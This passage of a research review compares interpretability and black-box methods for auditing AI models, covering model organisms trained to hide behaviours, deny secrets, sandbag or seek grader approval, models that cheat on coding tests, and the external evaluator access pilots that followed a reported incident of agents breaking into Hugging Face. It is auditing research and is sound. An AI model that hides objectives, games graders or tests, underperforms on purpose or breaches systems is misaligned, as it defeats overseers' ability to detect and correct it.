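To find out why most tools didn't help, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into one score per field for 80 of the car models, using the five fields with two possible values. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores came from the field itself, its value, and whether the model's rule used it.

| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
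|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient saliency | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens tended to give the same fields high scores whatever the rule. This makes sense because a model has to represent a car's colour to read a sentence that mentions it, even if colour doesn't affect the decision. But the model's gradients are low for a field it ignores.

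This analysis may slightly understate how well the logit lens works. Its score for a field was the average logit of the field's name, so a clue that appeared under another word would not have counted. But GPT-5.1 did no better with the tool's ordinary output.

Poor presentation of the results also seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, a programming agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator. It ran 78 experiments and discarded more than 45 ideas, including some that used sparse autoencoder features, attention weights and hidden states. The best version still relied on relevance patching and raised accuracy on the car models from 80.7% to 82.7%.

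Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) raise a more serious doubt in *How to train your model organism*, which found that Pando's training had damaged its models. The models that learned only to answer yes or no scored 85.7% as high as the original Gemma on a test of ordinary conversation. The researchers retrained 80 of these models on the same rules with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a gentler method that teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, and then reran nine of the tools. The logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability, and changes in that ability accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its improvement. Some of the logit lens's poor performance in Pando may therefore be a side effect of the training, although a correlation across 80 models can't establish this.

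Wang, Bau and Wallace also show how much luck affects a single test. They ran the investigator with relevance patching five times on one model with a three-field rule. It never wrote the right rule, its answer changed nearly every time, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Pando's averages over 240 models per group are much more reliable than any single case.

### Planted flaws in medical models

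In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave an investigator much more freedom than Pando's investigators, who could not choose their ten examples. They used the records of a large stroke trial to train eight models, four to predict death within six months and four to predict death or dependency at six months. Each group of four had a logistic regression, a neural network and two models based on small decision rules. They then made three flawed copies of each model, which gave them 24 flawed models and eight clean ones.

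One copy predicted too low a risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The subgroup and step flaws could change a 50% risk to 27% or 73%.

GPT-6 Astra investigated every model three times. It could write code and send the model any inputs, but it saw only the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed risk factors. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the results are closer to 24 independent tests than to 72, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%.

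A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws. They knew which kinds of flaw to search for and gave the script a list of known risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, but its instructions named the three kinds of problem to report. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would notice a kind of flaw that nobody had mentioned. The ability to notice such flaws is the main reason to prefer a general investigator to a script.

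GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that Liu and Yang had not planted. A program could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 655 of them (60%) failed. Most of the failures weren't inventions:

| What the program found for the 655 failed reports | Reports |
|---|---|
| The problem existed but was below the size threshold | 412 |
| The problem existed only for some patients | 79 |
| No sign of the problem | 164 |

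Nearly all the undersized problems were small steps in the models built from decision rules, which naturally produce steps. Liu and Yang devised these categories after seeing the results. The first category has no minimum size, so it includes steps too small to matter. The 164 reports with no sign of a problem make up 15% of those the program could check.

A user who doesn't know whether a model has a serious flaw can't rely on the order in which GPT-6 Astra lists problems. It listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but it also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and the first problem listed passed the check in only six of those 21. Liu and Yang recommend having a program check each report before a person reads it.

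An accurate description of a model can still be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, but only 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs.

### Weights or queries

Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of only two models, the clean neural networks. They asked it to write a surrogate for each and measured R², the share of the variation in a network's output that the surrogate reproduced. R² averaged 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. This tested how well GPT-6 Astra could describe a network, not whether it could find flaws. Repeating the test on the flawed copies would have been pointless, because Liu and Yang added each flaw to a model's output instead of training it into the weights.

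Liu and Yang's earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), does compare the two kinds of access on planted behaviour. They simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage and planted a relationship in the data, such as a risk of death that starts to rise when a made-up laboratory value passes 6. Networks trained on this data learned the relationship, so their weights contained it.

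When GPT-6 Astra had the weights in its prompt and no tools, it recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but in only 4 of 6 runs on networks with 3,457. It had planned a numerical search that it couldn't carry out by reading alone. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded every time on networks with up to 38,401 weights. Those successes include 27 runs in which the tool held the weights and 12 in which it returned only predictions.

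GPT-6 Astra also did not need the weights to find a flaw in the training labels. Liu and Yang trained one network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. GPT-6 Astra, when it had the calculation tool, identified this group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. It needed the weights only to repair the network, and a script repaired it better.

These results are good evidence that weights added little in this setting, but the setting favours queries. The networks had at most 20 inputs and fairly smooth outputs, so a program could detect most of what mattered by varying the inputs one or two at a time. Liu and Yang also mention an experiment by Nusrat and Nusrat on small networks for planning radiotherapy, in which a language model did better with the weights than with queries. However, the model had no calculator and its number of queries was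 limited. Liu and Yang conclude that the budget for calculations and queries matters more than whether the weights are visible.

### Hidden behaviour in chatbots

A chatbot accepts any text, so nobody can search its inputs systematically. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an investigator can find hidden behaviour under these conditions. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation, while others, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear more rarely. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

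The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0%. All three used a helper model to write many varied prompts, send them to the target in unusual formats and collect the answers. Without the helper, the same prompting techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so the gain came from automating the search as well as from the techniques.

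Tools that read or changed activations were less useful, and their value depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations that displayed it or with invented documents that described it. They also used a weaker and a stronger method to train the models not to disclose it.

| How the behaviour was planted | Secrecy training | Effect of white-box tools compared with chat alone |
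|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Success rose from 33.5% to 34.4% |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 points |

A team would conclude that white-box tools help if it tested only the models in the top row, and that they hinder if it tested only those in the bottom row. The training method also changed the difficulty of the whole task. Average success across all tools was 51.3% for the models in the top row and 22.2% for those in the bottom row.

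The averages also hide some large effects on single behaviours. One set of models was sceptical of laws to regulate AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. For the version trained on documents with weaker secrecy, chat alone revealed this in one run of 16. A sparse autoencoder raised the number to 8 and an activation oracle raised it to 14, though two of the helper-model tools reached 15. Another set of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped to find this behaviour, while one of the helper-model tools found it in 14 or 15 runs of 16.

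A tool can fail this test even if its output contains the right clue, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A tool can also mislead the investigator. Steering a model's activations towards honesty made it confess to faults it didn't have, and success fell to 22.3% as the investigator followed false leads.

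The white-box tools that read activations may also have been at a disadvantage because they used 50 general prompts, where a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances may leave few signs. The helper-model tools, by contrast, could write prompts tailored to what the investigator already suspected.

### Secrets and hidden aims

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One family gives hints about a secret word. Another follows an encoded instruction in the prompt. The third answers as if the user is a woman or, in some versions, a man. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without a tool's output.

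When the investigator asked about the secret directly, prompting techniques worked best for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, succeeding more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also improved on using the conversation alone for these two secrets, but by less. Almost nothing worked for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations may contain no sign of it.

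White-box tools did better on ordinary questions, where the model had to use what it knew, and they raised the success rate in most cases. The same readings gave little or no help when researchers took them from the original models, which had no planted secret. This shows that the tools had picked up the secret and weren't just giving the investigator good ideas.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could uncover a model's hidden aim. They trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic graders used in its training, even where the grading was faulty, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its aim. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams found it. Some used sparse autoencoder features to help.

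The team that failed could only query the model, while the successful teams had access to its weights and could also search its training data. The training data may have been decisive, so the result doesn't establish that access to weights helped. Because only one team had the weaker access, differences in skill or luck could also explain the result.

Audits by people generally yield few trials, because a team can't repeat a test once it has learned the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar contest involving models that deliberately underperformed on tests. It had ten models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate how often any method works. Such contests are better for discovering how methods fail. AuditBench's automated investigator is less capable than a good human team, but Sheshadri and colleagues used it for more than 11,000 runs.

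### Why the results differ

The studies gave their investigators different tasks and different opportunities to query the model.

| Study | What the investigator had to find | Queries allowed | Whether internals helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | A decision rule | Ten random inputs | Yes, through gradients |
| Liu and Yang, simulated patients | A relationship or a biased subgroup | As many as time allowed | No measurable difference |
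| Sheshadri and colleagues | A habit or loyalty | A long conversation | On some models, but less than the best prompting |
| Cywiński and colleagues | A fact or instruction | One exchange | Yes, but less than prompting in two families of three |
| Marks and colleagues | A hidden aim | Varied by team | Unclear, because access to training data varied too |

The studies disagree less about particular tools than they seem to. Relevance patching did best in Pando, but neither AuditBench nor the study of secrets tested it. The logit lens helped to reveal secrets but not decision rules. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that this is because an investigator looking for a secret, such as a word or the user's gender, only needs to know what the model represents, while one looking for a decision rule has to know which of many represented facts affect the answer.

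The value of queries depends heavily on how much a model reveals in its own words. Pando controlled this deliberately, but in other experiments it varies by accident. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained medical models to have one of three biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. When the models acted on their bias, they mentioned it in their written reasoning 79% of the time for race, 44% for gender and 9% for age. An investigator using only queries did best on race and worst on age.

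In this experiment, white-box tools did not reliably make up for what the models left unsaid. All three tools helped with race, which the models already mentioned readily. On age, steering the model towards honesty made the investigator less successful. In one case the steered model invented a prescription for lithium, and the investigator spent the whole run on a false theory about that drug and never tested the patient's age.

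Differences that come from how researchers plant a behaviour are the hardest to interpret. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant each of three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely between training methods, and the method that produced the most readable models for one habit was often not the best for another. Repeating the training with the examples in a different order made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation.

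Training on a narrow set of examples can leave unnaturally clear traces in a model's activations. In an early version of the study by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box tools did unrealistically well on the secret word for this reason. The researchers fixed the problem by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. This fix may not be reliable. Szablewski and colleagues added an equal amount of unrelated data in eight comparisons, and the accuracy of activation oracles fell in two, rose in two and stayed about the same in four.

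Szablewski and colleagues also planted the habit by training a model on the answers of another model, of a different design, that already had it. Activation oracles identified the habit in these newly trained models 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained in the usual ways, although both kinds showed it about equally often. The tools did best when they could compare a model's activations with those of a version without the habit, which an auditor of a commercial model may not have. Success rates on planted behaviour may therefore overstate how well the tools find behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), no activation-based tool predicted such behaviour better than the transcript alone.

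## Tests on naturally occurring behaviour and with human users

Reading activations sometimes helped investigators find planted behaviour, but an ordinary model's oddities are not planted. Researchers can still find what triggers an oddity by changing one thing in a prompt and checking whether the behaviour stops. *Would this change your answer?*, from August 2026, describes CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that automates this. All four of its developers had worked on activation oracles, and three had also worked on natural-language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want these tools to fail.

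### Finding a cause by editing the prompt

CHIVE works in four steps:

1. A target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt.
3. The same model edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, the target gives 30 new answers and another model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
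4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script that contained this function:

```
randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min
```

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, but "multiplier" and "offset" didn't. Gemma seems to have inferred the range from the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

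An investigation like this costs one or two dollars and needs only black-box access to the target. It shows which part of the prompt matters, but not what happens inside the model or why training produced the behaviour.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

The researchers used these experiments to test three tools that read activations. They wrote claims of the form "this edit will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They based true claims on edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false claims on edits that had changed it by at most 15. The false claims were plausible, because the investigator had thought these edits worth trying. They removed claims with vague causes, with edits that changed several things at once, or with results that didn't repeat, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

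A second language model, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions, it could use one tool up to five times. The table gives the results for Gemma as AUROC, the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim more probable than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
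|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either. Allowing more tool calls made no difference. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting each tool's prompts and settings but found none that helped.

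The researchers attribute this to the tools' outputs almost never stating a cause. They usually mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 true claims about Gemma, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the connection for three, or 0.6%. Checking the descriptions for every token in the conversation, instead of only those the predictor chose, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer hints were common, but they mostly repeated information already available to the predictor in the transcript.

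The descriptions did improve some predictions. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, when it was a by-product of a program that reconstructs source code. The predictor first attributed the mistake to the surrounding code. But the descriptions mentioned only compiler optimisation, which suggested a memorised association. Gemma made the same mistake when given the fragment alone.

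In another case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" although the user hadn't named one. It had copied the default value from the settings of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly answered that changing the default would have no effect. The predictor had answered correctly without the descriptions.

Gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on claims where it didn't. When a description didn't mention a cause, the predictor may have treated that as evidence that there was none.

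### Why planted behaviour is easier to find

A planted secret often shows up in a model's activations without appearing in the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. But the trigger for a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, and the model represents it along with everything else there. In Pando, too, most tools showed which facts a model represented but not which ones affected its decision.

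CHIVE doesn't show that internals are useless for finding causes. The researchers let the predictor read activations but not change them, because steering or activation patching would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also didn't test gradient methods. This gap is important because relevance patching did best in Pando, and gradients measure the link between a part of the input and the output, which the other tools left out. Calculating gradients doesn't require editing the prompt, so a read-only rule needn't exclude them. They might still predict the effects of large edits badly, because a gradient describes only small changes.

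Every behaviour in the test also had a trigger that anyone who can query the model could reveal by editing the input. Interpretability tools are more valuable when no such experiment is possible, for example when a developer wants to know whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected a test. The researchers argue that failure on the easier problem is a bad sign for the harder one. This seems right for the question of whether the suspicion caused the behaviour. It applies less to whether the model had the suspicion at all, because activation-based tools have done better on questions about what a model represents.

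Some researchers defend these tools as a source of ideas to test by other means. To check this, the CHIVE team took four causes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found with natural-language autoencoders, including the planned rhyme. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, both models named the right cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The autoencoders may therefore have added little in these cases. But the test covered only four cases, and people who already knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which could have made the causes easier to guess.

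The team also tested whether a model can use its own internals to predict its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on thousands of claims about itself, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. The models appear to have learned from the examples without drawing on private knowledge of themselves.

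### How researchers evaluate visual tools

Visual analytics tools are for people, who are slower and more expensive to test than a language model that can make thousands of predictions overnight. Subramonyam and Hullman reviewed how researchers evaluate these tools. From 414 candidate papers, they found 76 that met their criteria, chose 52 of those, and spent two to three hours on each. Their sample includes DataDebugger, ActiVis, LSTMVis, DECE and the What-If Tool.

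| What the paper reported | Papers out of 52 |
|---|---|
| A case study or example of use | 52 |
| Users' opinions of the tool | 34 |
| A change that someone made after using the tool | 27 |
| The effect of such a change on the model or its training | 19 |
| How well people performed with the tool | 8 |

Visual tools mostly display a model's performance, and few of the papers on them measured how well people did with the tool. Two exceptions are the papers on DataDebugger, which tracked the accuracy of the corrected labels, and RuleMatrix, which gave users set tasks. Of the 27 papers that reported a change, only 15 had experts make it. In the other 12, the tool's developers made it as part of an example.

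The people who took part were often few and unrepresentative. In half of the papers, researchers consulted machine-learning experts about what a tool should do, but only five of these papers also involved specialists in the field where the model would be used, such as medicine. The groups had 2 to 20 members, and in three papers the researchers served as their own experts. Several teams asked the same people to help design a tool and then to judge it, which makes a favourable verdict more likely.

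A case study can show only that a tool helped someone once. The papers typically presented one to three successful examples and rarely reported how long the team had searched for them. Many used datasets such as ImageNet, whose patterns researchers already knew, so a tool could appear to succeed by showing its developers what they expected to see.

Visual tools can also mislead people who use them to improve a model. One concern in the questionnaire by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues was that people who steer training through a display might "fish" for the result they want. Checking the model on new data would reveal some of these false improvements, but only about a third of the 52 papers reported any measured effect on a model.

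These counts involve judgement. Subramonyam and Hullman both read five trial papers but split the rest of the sample between them, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed. They also included only papers with some form of evaluation, so the wider literature may well be weaker. They consider many of the papers useful as design studies, but think the papers' claims go beyond what a design study can establish.

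### Experiments with users

Comparing people who see an explanation with people who don't gives better evidence than asking users whether they liked a tool. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) made this comparison in *Neural Transparency*, using a display built from a language model's activations. They asked 80 people to write a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot. One group saw a chart of the personality their prompt was likely to produce, with traits such as empathy and flattery, while the other saw only definitions of the traits. Both groups could chat with the bot for ten minutes and revise the prompt.

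To score a trait, the researchers first collected the model's activations while it gave, for example, empathetic and cold answers. The difference between the two averages is a list of numbers, b, that points from cold to empathetic. They then compared it with a, the activations at the last token of the user's prompt:

```
score = (a · b) / |b|
```

The bars again stand for length. If a is (3, 4) and b is (2, 0), the score is (3 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 2 = 3. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that users could compare traits.

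People rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, but it had little measurable effect. The two groups revised their prompts about equally often, produced chatbots with similar scores and felt equally able to predict unintended behaviour. However, the group with the chart trusted its chatbots more, at 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13. The extra trust could be harmful, since people may rely on a chatbot they can't predict any better than they could without the chart.

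But the increase in trust is weak evidence. It was the only significant difference among about ten comparisons of questionnaire answers, and the change in trust from before the chat to after it didn't differ between the groups. The lack of other effects isn't conclusive either. With about 40 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.63 standard deviations, so a smaller benefit could easily go undetected.

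Karny and colleagues also report that users misjudged 11 of 15 traits, typically expecting more honesty and less flattery than the scores showed. But they compared the users' guesses with scores from activations, not with what the chatbots wrote. The scores for making up facts tracked that trait only loosely, even in prompts designed to produce it. The users guessed before seeing the chart, so we can't tell from the study whether the chart made them more accurate. One participant's experience suggests that it might sometimes help. They had asked for honesty, the chart indicated that the chatbot wouldn't prioritise it, and the chatbot then gave false information.

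*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 online workers studied five examples of an image classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on seven new images. Some saw explanations with the examples, some saw none, and a third group saw heatmaps that showed what stands out in a picture but contained no information about the classifier. The third group predicted worse than the people who saw no explanation. A heatmap that looks relevant but isn't can therefore make people's predictions worse, so it is sensible to test new explanations against an uninformative one.

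Doctors have also tested explanations, but the 31 medical studies that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed typically included fewer than 25 clinicians each. Explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and their confidence in a diagnosis, though added confidence is useful only if it rises more for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones. The explanations often also made the work more mentally demanding and didn't match the way doctors reason.

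None of this work directly compares explanations from internals with explanations from inputs and outputs. A fair test would give two groups the same model and the same time. One group would see a display of activations and the other a selection of the model's answers, and both would then predict its behaviour on new prompts. Without such tests, we can't tell whether explanations from internals are worth the extra effort for users.

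### Who can use which tools

A tool that works is still useless to people who lack the access it needs. Customers of a commercial chatbot can usually only query it, and the same is often true of regulators and outside auditors. The table shows typical access, which varies by company and contract.

| Who | Usual access | Tools they can use |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of a hosted model | Queries | Edited prompts, surrogates and sampled Shapley values |
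| Outside evaluators | Queries, sometimes with the chain of thought | The same, plus a reading of the model's reasoning |
| People who download an open-weight model | Weights, activations and gradients | All of these, plus probes, sparse autoencoders and relevance patching |
| Developers | All of this, plus the training data | Every kind of tool, including influence functions |

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish access to a model from information about it and time to study it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. *Frontier AI Auditing*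 (2026) describes access to internals as "highly limited" in practice and dependent on the developer's discretion.

Grey-box access, such as seeing the probabilities behind a model's next word, can reveal behaviour that sampling misses. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of replying "yes" to a dangerous request. An evaluator who collects 50 answers has a 36% chance of never seeing a "yes", while one who can see the probabilities will find the 2% with one query. This access carries a risk for the company, because people can use the probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design.

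Evaluators also need time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. Access to weights might have added little in that time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that analysing large models and complex behaviour takes much more time and computing power, partly because the relevant calculations may be spread over many components. Many tools also have parts that must be trained separately for each model.

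Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that in September 2026, leading AI companies promised outside evaluators access like that of their own employees. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model isn't enough. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Apollo argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

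OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. The other two assessors are Goodfire and METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models.

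| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the company's monitoring |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |

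Only Goodfire's task is described mainly in terms of internals. Depending on the task, the assessors can also get training data, source code, monitoring records, conversations with staff and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Most of this is what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" information, so in practice "deeper access" often means learning more about how a company trains and uses a model rather than reading its activations.

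The pilots are too new to show what this access adds, but Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI gives one example. Apollo found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what a grader would prefer over what users had asked for. An evaluator who saw only the finished model would miss this trend, but might detect it with queries alone if given several checkpoints.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Goodfire's work seems to him much like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally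 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions.
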